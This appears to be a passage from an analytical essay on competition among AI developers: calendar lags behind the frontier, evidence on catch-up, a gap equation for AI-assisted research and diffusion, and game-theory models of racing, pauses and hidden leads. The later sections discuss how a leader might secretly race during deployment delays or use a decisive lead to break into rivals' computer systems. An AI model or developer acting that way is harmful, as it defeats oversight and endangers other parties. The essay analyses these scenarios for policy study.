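At least one change in the lead is too large to be explained by the timing of releases. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The better of the two beat the previous leader, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 6.6 points, which was more than the roughly 6 points other models were gaining in a year. This was leapfrogging only if OpenAI had actually been behind before the release, and the public scores can't establish that.

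The gaps between releases also create an information lag, which could help a follower that can speed up before the leader finds out.

### How far behind the followers are

There are two common ways to measure how far a follower is behind the leader. The capability gap is the current difference in level between them. The calendar lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. At a steady pace, the lag equals the gap divided by the rate of progress, so at 14 ECI points a year, a 7-point gap is a six-month lag. If both competitors speed up, the gap can widen even if the lag stays the same.

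News reports often give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6 percent behind American ones in June 2026, compared with 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the figure at about 3 percent.

Such percentages can be misleading because they depend on where the scale starts. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 on the ECI, only 3 percent less than Claude Fable 5. GPT-4 scored only 22 percent less than Fable 5, despite being more than three years older. Kimi K3's score fell between those of the leading American models from February and March, so it was a little over four months behind.

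The apparent lead also depends on which rival model is used for comparison. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a ranking based on users' preferences. The two models also had almost the same ECI score, but Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship the month before.

Several groups have estimated the lag in calendar time. Epoch AI compared Chinese models with American ones and, in a separate analysis, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago closed models first matched the best open ones, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

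| Follower | Period or date | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
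| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | December 3, 2026 | 177 days |

Part of the variation comes from the definition of catching up. For open-weight models, Epoch looks for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the open one, given the uncertainty in both scores. This gives a lag of four months. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months.

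The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. A follower that releases a model every four months, each three months behind on release day, is five months behind on average. Raschka's release-day figures for earlier models, such as 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 95 days for Kimi K3, therefore measure the lag at its smallest.

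The choice of tests makes the largest difference to the estimated length of a lead. In DeepSeek's reported results, its V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three well-known mathematics tests, almost as much as the best American model. On an unpublished programming test, it scored 44 percent and the American model scored 78. When every strong model scores near the maximum on a test, the results can show only a small lead. Developers can also tune their models to tests they know.

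These figures give no sign that the followers have given up or overtaken the leader. On the updated ECI, the best Chinese model was 3 points behind the best American one when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 9 points behind that December, and 5 points behind after Kimi K3's release. Every model that led the index up to June 2026 was American. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as Chinese developers faced export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training on a rival's outputs).

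### Testing whether followers catch up

A steady lag could mean that followers work hard to close the gap, or that everyone improves at a similar rate. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines whether developers improve more where they are behind. It uses ratings from LM Arena, a site where users choose the better of two models' answers. The ratings work like those in chess, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of their comparisons.

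Raman and colleagues studied 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. In each of eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, they compared how much the new model improved on the old one with how far the old one had trailed its best rival. After adjusting for each developer's usual strengths and for general progress in each category, they found that when the old model had trailed by 10 more points, the new one improved by 4.8 more points on average.

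A result like this can arise from regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low measurement to be followed by a more normal one. Suppose a model's true rating is 1,400, but unlucky votes leave it at 1,390 while its best rival is at 1,420. It appears to trail by 30 points instead of 20. The developer's next model is no better, but its votes are not unlucky, so it is rated 1,400. The data then contain a 30-point deficit followed by a 10-point improvement that came only from luck in the votes.

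To check for this, Raman and colleagues subtracted the effect they would expect the known uncertainty in the ratings to produce. The estimate fell only from 4.87 points to 4.80. They also randomly split 116,257 individual comparisons in half and rated the same models on each half. Any apparent improvement between the halves had to be luck, and it came to about 1 point for each 10 points of deficit. The comparisons covered only four months and three of the eight categories, but they make it unlikely that luck in the voting explains most of the result.

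Luck in research is harder to exclude. If a new model is weaker at coding than usual for its developer, the next one will probably be better even if the developer ignores its rivals. The statistical method makes this problem worse by comparing each developer with its own average over only about nine releases. With so few releases, even scores that drifted at random, with no tendency to catch up, would produce a slope of roughly 3 points in 10. The figure of 4.8 therefore probably overstates how much developers catch up.

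Raman and colleagues also separated a developer's own weakness from its rival's strength. A developer's own weakness predicted improvement, but they found no evidence that a stronger rival led to a better new model. Action-reaction implies that it should, at least if developers respond in the category where they are behind. The sample excludes developers that replaced their best model fewer than four times, so it contains few of the followers most likely to have given up.

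The field has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first and tenth models on LM Arena fell by 53 percent, and the gap between the first and fiftieth fell by 66 percent. Some of this narrowing probably came from followers catching up, but some may have come from the growing number of models, since a longer list usually has more models near the top and one developer can fill several places. If new entrants alone explained the crowding, the number of developers within 100 points of the leader should have risen at a similar rate to the number within 200 points. Instead, the first rose 2.4-fold and the second only 1.4-fold.

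### Which developers have left

Under epsilon-preemption, developers close behind the leader would have left the race. Several developers in Epoch's early data have no scored model after May 2024, including MosaicML, Stability AI, Baichuan, 01.AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. None was near the front, and their best model, 01.AI's Yi-34B, was 9 points behind GPT-4 in November 2023. Some may have continued without appearing in the index, since Epoch scores only models with enough public test results.

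On August 2, 2025, seven developers had a model within 9 points of the leader: OpenAI, Google, xAI, Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A year later, all seven were still within 9 points, and Meta had joined them. New developers also entered, including Thinking Machines, whose first models in the index date from July 2026.

Meta and Amazon show that a developer can recover from a large deficit. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was about 12 points behind the leader in April 2025, but its Muse Spark was 6 points behind a year later. In December 2024, Amazon's Nova Pro scored lower than GPT-4 had 21 months earlier. Two years later, Amazon had the best American open-weight model, about six months behind by Raschka's measure. The two Amazon figures come from different indices, but that doesn't explain such a large change.

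The French company Mistral still develops models but has fallen further behind the frontier. Its best model was about three and a half months behind in July 2024, and a new Mistral model was about 16 months behind in April 2026. A developer in this position may still do good business with cheaper or more specialised models, although it has stopped competing for the lead. Counting only companies that shut down would miss this kind of withdrawal.

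### What the followers spend

Figures on research spending are much poorer than those on performance. Epoch's estimates of the computing power that developers used to train particular models give some indication, although they leave out experiments and failed attempts. Elon Musk's xAI used roughly $5\times10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. OpenAI used about $6.6\times10^{25}$ for GPT-5, which came out a month later. Epoch calls both estimates speculative, but if they are roughly right, the follower used more than seven times as much computing as the leader. Grok 4 came within a point of the top of the ECI, but as of mid-2026 xAI had never led the index. The follower's greater effort fits action-reaction in Doraszelski's sense, even though the lead didn't change.

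DeepSeek roughly tripled its training computing between V3 in December 2024 and V4 Pro in April 2026, to about $9.7\times10^{24}$ operations. That was only a seventh of the estimate for GPT-5, which V4 Pro matched in CAISI's tests. A follower can apparently stay close with less effort than the leader, as in the patent-race models with imitation. General improvements in training methods during the eight months between GPT-5 and V4 Pro probably explain some of the difference too.

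DW describes a similar contrast between countries. American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on advancing the frontier, while Chinese companies, with limited access to the best chips, have concentrated on models good enough for most uses. These figures show that some followers increased their effort, but not whether they did so because they had fallen behind, since leaders' computing budgets were rising too.

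### Whether the prize pays for only one developer

Developers that are months behind keep investing, which suggests that the natural monopoly condition does not hold for current AI products. A developer in second place can still sell its model, whereas the loser of a patent race may get nothing.

Even a fairly small payoff for second place can change the outcome. In the first numerical case, with a prize of 100 and two years of preparation, two firms that never quit would each lose 10 on average. If the loser received 20 when the race ended, both would break even. If the loser received more than 20, a small lead would no longer drive the follower out.

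Usage data suggest that the rewards are spreading across more developers. Raman and colleagues examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. They found that the effective number of developers, meaning the number of equally popular developers that would produce the same concentration of usage, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Developers also kept some distinct strengths, so a model that is second overall may be the best choice for a particular task. However, OpenRouter carries only part of the market, and a developer whose models are heavily used may not make a profit.

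Falling prices could still make second place unprofitable. Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than Claude Opus 4.8, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) questioned how long American laboratories could keep charging premium prices. If competition between similar models pushes prices down to the cost of running them, developers cannot recover their research costs while their models are level. A developer would then need a clear lead to make money, as in Vickers's model with price competition.

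Followers may also stay in the race at a loss for some time. Google, Meta and Amazon can pay for AI research out of other businesses, and investors may fund a developer because they expect a much larger prize later. Followers' persistence is therefore good evidence that they expect second place, or a later chance at first, to be worth the cost, but weaker evidence that customers will eventually spend enough to support all of them.

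## Whether AI-assisted research makes a lead grow

Followers have stayed within months of the AI frontier so far, but that could change as AI systems do more of the research. The developer with the best model also has the best research assistant, which should help it build the next model sooner. But followers learn from the leader. Whether the lead grows depends on which effect is stronger, and on whether we measure the lead in capability or in time.

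### The gap equation

Suppose the leader's capability $F$ grows by $a+\phi F$ a month. Here $a$ is the progress that people would make without help from AI, and $\phi$ is the extra monthly progress that each unit of capability makes possible. The follower, with capability $F_B$, does research in the same way. It also closes a share $\delta$ of the gap each month through diffusion, which means the spread of the leader's know-how to its rivals. So

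$$\frac{dF}{dt}=a+\phi F,\qquad \frac{dF_B}{dt}=a+\phi F_B+\delta\,(F-F_B).$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the capability gap $G$:

$$\frac{dG}{dt}=(\phi-\delta)\,G.$$

If $\phi$ is 0.10 and $\delta$ is 0.15, the gap shrinks by about 5 percent a month and halves in about 14 months. If we swap the two numbers, the gap doubles in the same time.

Without diffusion, the calendar lag stays constant while the gap grows, because the follower passes through the same levels as the leader at the same speeds, only later. With diffusion, a calendar lag of $\ell$ months shrinks so that $1-e^{-\phi\ell}$ falls at the rate $\delta$. The table starts from a lag of six months.

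| $\phi$ | $\delta$ | Capability gap after 14 months | Calendar lag after 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 4 times as wide | 6 months |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | half as wide | 0.6 months |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | twice as wide | 1.1 months |

In the last row, the gap doubles while the lag almost disappears. The leader is eight times as fast by then, so in about a month it covers twice the distance it used to cover in six.

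The value of $\phi$ also depends on the scale used to measure capability. If a test score rises by the same amount every year, growth is linear in points, but it is exponential on a scale that counts every ten extra points as a doubling of capability. The calendar lag is the same on both scales. Someone who claims that the gap is widening therefore needs a reason to care about the scale they use, such as a link to profits or military power.

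### A follower with slower research

The lags in the last two rows shrink much faster than real ones have, probably because real followers are slower at research as well as behind. Suppose that at any given level of capability, the follower's own research is only $s$ times as fast as the leader's was at that level. The lag then settles at

$$\ell^*=\frac1\phi\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\phi\,(1-s)}{\delta}\right),$$

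which is close to $(1-s)/\delta$ when $\phi$ is small. With $s$ at 0.2 and $\delta$ at 0.10, the follower stays about 8 months behind if AI doesn't help with research at all, and about 6.7 months behind if $\phi$ is 0.05. The lag is shorter in the second case because the follower has a wider gap to learn from at any given lag. Once the lag has settled, the capability gap grows at the rate $\phi$, even if $\delta$ is larger.

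So AI assistance that helps both developers equally widens the capability gap but doesn't lengthen the calendar lag. The lag grows if the follower's research becomes slower relative to the leader's, for instance because the follower has fewer chips to run AI researchers on, or if diffusion slows. Halving $\delta$ to 0.05 in the second case would lengthen the lag from 6.7 months to nearly 12.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

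The most detailed evidence on $\phi$ comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

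In the gap equation, the leader's pace grows at the rate $\phi$. The middles of METR's two periods are about 15 months apart, so a doubling between them implies a $\phi$ of about 0.045 a month. The lower and higher figures imply about 0.017 and 0.07. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which would lower the central figure to about 0.04. All these estimates assume a smooth acceleration.

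The central estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, making its later progress look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

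Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. He adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller for messier work.

Anthropic's own public estimate was slightly lower. In August it said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document described a factor above two as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold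 for automated research.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the laboratory credited one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. The next month, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

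The two statements can both be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace. AI would then be a major cause of progress without accelerating it.

Another reason a great deal of AI-written code may produce only a modest speed-up is that programming is only part of a researcher's work. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the speed, unless researchers found ways to replace the other work with more programming. Experiments also need chips, which AI assistants don't supply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) therefore tracks the use of AI agents separately from results such as experiments run and capability scores.

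In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested the more creative part of research by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. These results suggest that, for now, AI mostly speeds up the testing of human ideas. They are a reason to expect $\phi$ to be lower than one would guess from the volume of AI-written code.

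If the estimates for Anthropic and Google are both right, the calendar lag depends more on the difference between them than on either figure alone. Suppose two developers start level and only one doubles its pace. After a year, the slower one gets to where the faster one was at six months, so it is six months behind. But the two laboratories used different indices, and the 1.4 figure suggests that the true difference is smaller.

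### How quickly progress reaches followers

Nobody has measured $\delta$ nearly as carefully. A steady lag isn't enough to determine $\delta$, because the lag also depends on the follower's own research. If we ignore acceleration, a steady seven-month lag is consistent with a $\delta$ of 0.11 when the follower's own research is a fifth as fast as the leader's, and with a $\delta$ of 0.014 when it is nine tenths as fast. The first value is well above the estimate of $\phi$ from Anthropic, and the second is well below it.

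Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, is the most disputed channel. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes one American official calling distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The American government has an interest in restricting distillation and the developers have an interest in playing it down, so neither account is enough to establish how large the effect is.

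Distillation can't put a follower ahead of the leader, just as imitation can't in step-by-step models of innovation. Distillation also works only on AI models that the follower can query.

Publication can spread a method further. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained them. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and described its training method, which any laboratory could then use. DeepSeek may have worked out most of the method itself once it knew such models were possible, so the four-month gap reflects both diffusion and independent research.

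Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and Thinking Machines. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from several leading laboratories, and in the year to April 2026 it halved its distance from the frontier. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so it is hard to say how much the new staff contributed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is some evidence that knowledge about automating research would spread quickly if it got out, and that it hasn't fully spread yet.

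### Unreleased models as hidden progress

A developer can use a new model in its own research before anyone outside has access to it, which slows diffusion. Suppose the leader advances by one unit a month. Each month, the follower adds 0.2 units through its own research and also closes 13.3 percent of its gap to the leader's public level. The follower settles six months behind if the leader releases everything at once, and nine months behind if the leader keeps each model private for three months. Each month of delay adds a month to the lag, at least where followers learn only from released models.

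Early release can also weaken the effect of AI-assisted research on the lead. If a follower can use the leader's best model as its research assistant, it gets the same help as the leader. Without any other diffusion, the capability gap then stays constant instead of growing at the rate $\phi$, and the follower's lag in calendar time shrinks as both speed up. A leader that wants to keep its advantage therefore has a reason to hold back its best research tools, even if selling them would be profitable.

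A company earns no revenue from a model that nobody can buy, which leaves it less money for chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes the link between revenue and chips as a flywheel. The revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold.

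If two companies started with equal revenue and spent the same share of it on chips, but one grew its revenue 10-fold in a year and the other 3.5-fold, the first would end the year with nearly three times as much computing power. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as some models assume, the first company's research would be about 1.7 times as fast. This difference in speed would increase the follower's lag in calendar time, whereas AI assistance available to both companies would not. But investors and other businesses also pay for chips, so a follower with lower AI revenue may still be able to keep up.

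### The first models of AI races

Economists and philosophers who model AI races have mostly asked whether competition makes developers careless. The best-known early model is in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI avoids causing a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

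Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at $1-e$ and a disaster at 0, so $e$ measures how much it minds losing. If the leader has a lead of $\Delta$ and chooses safety $x$, the second team can win only by choosing safety below $x-\Delta$. It would rather let the leader win as long as

$$x(1-e)\ge x-\Delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x\le \Delta/e.$$

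With a lead of 0.3 and an $e$ of 0.5, the leader can therefore set its safety level as high as 0.6. With half the lead, it can set it only as high as 0.3. The leader can be safer when its lead is larger or when its rival minds losing less. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams can be more reckless when they know more about each other's capabilities.

The lead in this model is fixed because each team chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* that questions about observing and responding to a rival therefore don't arise. The 2026 models add those responses, and some also add AI-assisted research and diffusion.

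### How long a leader could halt

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a version of the gap equation to study pauses in AI development. Besides the capability gap and the calendar lag, Gan measures a lead by the catch-up time, the number of months the leader could halt and stay ahead.

The catch-up time can be much longer than the calendar lag. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed $a$ and the leader halts with a gap of $G_0$, the follower draws level after

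$$T^*=\frac1\delta\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right).$$

In the earlier case, the follower is six months behind, makes 0.2 units of progress a month on its own and gets another 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower closes about two thirds of the gap in the first six months. It needs another six months to close the rest, because it has less and less left to learn from the leader. A follower that made the same initial monthly progress entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

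If the leader slows down but does not stop, the follower overtakes it only if the leader advances more slowly than the follower's own research does. The leader in this case would keep a lead of 2.25 units indefinitely at half its old speed.

In Gan's full model, capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Research becomes ten times as productive over that range, and computing power doubles every six months. Gan takes the six-month lag and a catch-up time of 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses $\delta$ to fit them. The resulting value of 10.6 percent a month therefore follows from the scenario and is not a measurement, and the same is true of the model's finding that diffusion initially supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress.

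When both sides race in Gan's equations, the leader reaches a capability of 1 after 18 months. Solving the equations for the follower gives a capability of about 0.35 on that date. The leader's lead in capability has grown about elevenfold, from 0.06 to 0.65, but its lead in time has fallen from six months to about five.

The measures diverge again when both sides observe a pause. The capability gap stays fixed and the calendar lag grows by a month every month, but the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. It falls because computing power keeps growing during the pause, and a follower that broke the agreement could use it. Under Gan's assumptions about payoffs and monitoring costs, an agreement to pause can hold only until about month 19.

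Secrecy has a large effect in this model. Halving the diffusion rate would let the leader pause for 15.2 months instead of 12 without losing its lead. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would extend the pause to 13.5 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without any diffusion.

### Restraint and hidden leads

In the two models by Fudenberg and Koh, a developer's top speed doesn't rise with its capability. Being ahead therefore doesn't enable a firm to go faster, and a lead grows only when one firm chooses to go more slowly than the other.

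In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops cannot restart. *Racing to Ruin* shows that if firms immediately see each other stop, neither goes beyond the point at which it would want to stop if its rival were frozen at the same level. Past that point, a firm that stops can count on its rival to follow. If firms see a stop only after a delay, each would rather stop second and keep a permanent lead. When the delay is fairly short, this leads them to push the technology too far, by an amount roughly proportional to the delay. When the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, even if neither firm doubts that the other is rational.

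In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady fraction $g$ of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only when the leading technology is ahead of safety research. When the risk is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leader may wait for safety research and let its rival catch up, after which both firms advance at the pace of safety research. When the risk is low, both firms race and the lead doesn't change.

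Unreleased models make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose each firm deploys its models $L$ months after building them, and sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys. Suppose also that a restrained firm advances only as fast as safety does, at a fraction $g$ of full speed. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead of $L(1-g)$ months of full-speed work before its restrained rival notices. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half of full speed, the lead is three months. From then on the rival can match the firm's speed but not exceed it, so the lead is permanent.

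To see how much delay is possible before restraint breaks down, suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 65 percent and cuts its rival's by 36 percent. Suppose also that firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, that $g$ is one half, and that the risk of disaster is constant whenever the technology is ahead of safety.

| Annual rate of disaster when technology is ahead of safety | Longest deployment delay at which both firms can hold back |
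|---|---|
| below 2.5% | none |
| 3% | about 3½ months |
| 5% | about 16 months |
| 25% or more | any delay |

At moderate risk, a developer could therefore gain from letting outsiders inspect its unreleased models, because its rival would have less reason to fear a hidden lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, working inside the company, could do this. But evidence that reassures a rival about a developer's pace may also help the rival go faster, as the redactions at Anthropic show.

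### The value of a head start

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three developers each choose a fixed share of computing power to spend on making their models more capable. They compete for a commercial prize, and a disaster caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. Under the same takeoff assumptions as Gan's other model, racing developers go from the first milestone to the last in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months.

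Most of the difference comes from the value of being early. In this model, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals would win the prize 55 percent of the time, and one six months ahead would win 44 percent, compared with a third if all three were level.

Gan chose these odds to make racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, so the odds are not evidence about the AI market. The developers also can't change their spending when they fall behind, which rules out both preemption and action-reaction.

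The model's result on openness doesn't depend on the exact odds. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk created by its own research, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish with a delay and keep some findings private, so part of the incentive to race would return.

### Could a lead become decisive?

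A lead is decisive if followers can no longer change the outcome, even if they keep improving. The argument that a lead in AI could become decisive doesn't require followers to fall further behind in time. In Gan's racing scenario, the follower is about five months behind when the leader has AI that surpasses human scientists. By then, research is ten times as productive as at the start for the same amount of computing power, so five months could bring as much progress as several years did before.

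Those months matter if the leader can use them to do something followers can't undo. It might learn to protect its own computer systems while breaking into everyone else's, or it might buy up scarce chips. Gan's main scenario assumes that the first arrival ends the danger from both sides, perhaps through a defensive intervention, and Gan acknowledges that this is an assumption. Assuming instead that the follower carries on to the end gives very different estimates of risk.

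There are several reasons to doubt that a short lead would be enough. Factories, clinical trials and power stations take time, however good the designs are. Rivals and governments would probably respond once they noticed the lead. Diffusion also gets stronger in absolute terms as the gap widens, since there is more to copy. A follower can also take the lead temporarily and still lose the race. In one of Gan's cases, the follower secretly advances during a three-year pause and overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after it resumes, because the follower can no longer copy and its own research is much slower.

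The estimates so far support a widening capability gap more than a lengthening calendar lag. Anthropic's acceleration would widen the gap if it continued and diffusion were slow, or if followers were slower at research to begin with. For the lag to grow, the leader would also need an advantage that followers couldn't share, such as more chips or private research tools. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to slow down. A leader that slowed down alone would give up some of its lead.

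A lead could also become decisive for commercial reasons without growing in calendar time, as in Proposition 1 of the 1983 paper. If six months of progress made a much larger difference in quality than it does today, customers might stop paying for the second-best model, and a lag that followers can now survive could drive them out.
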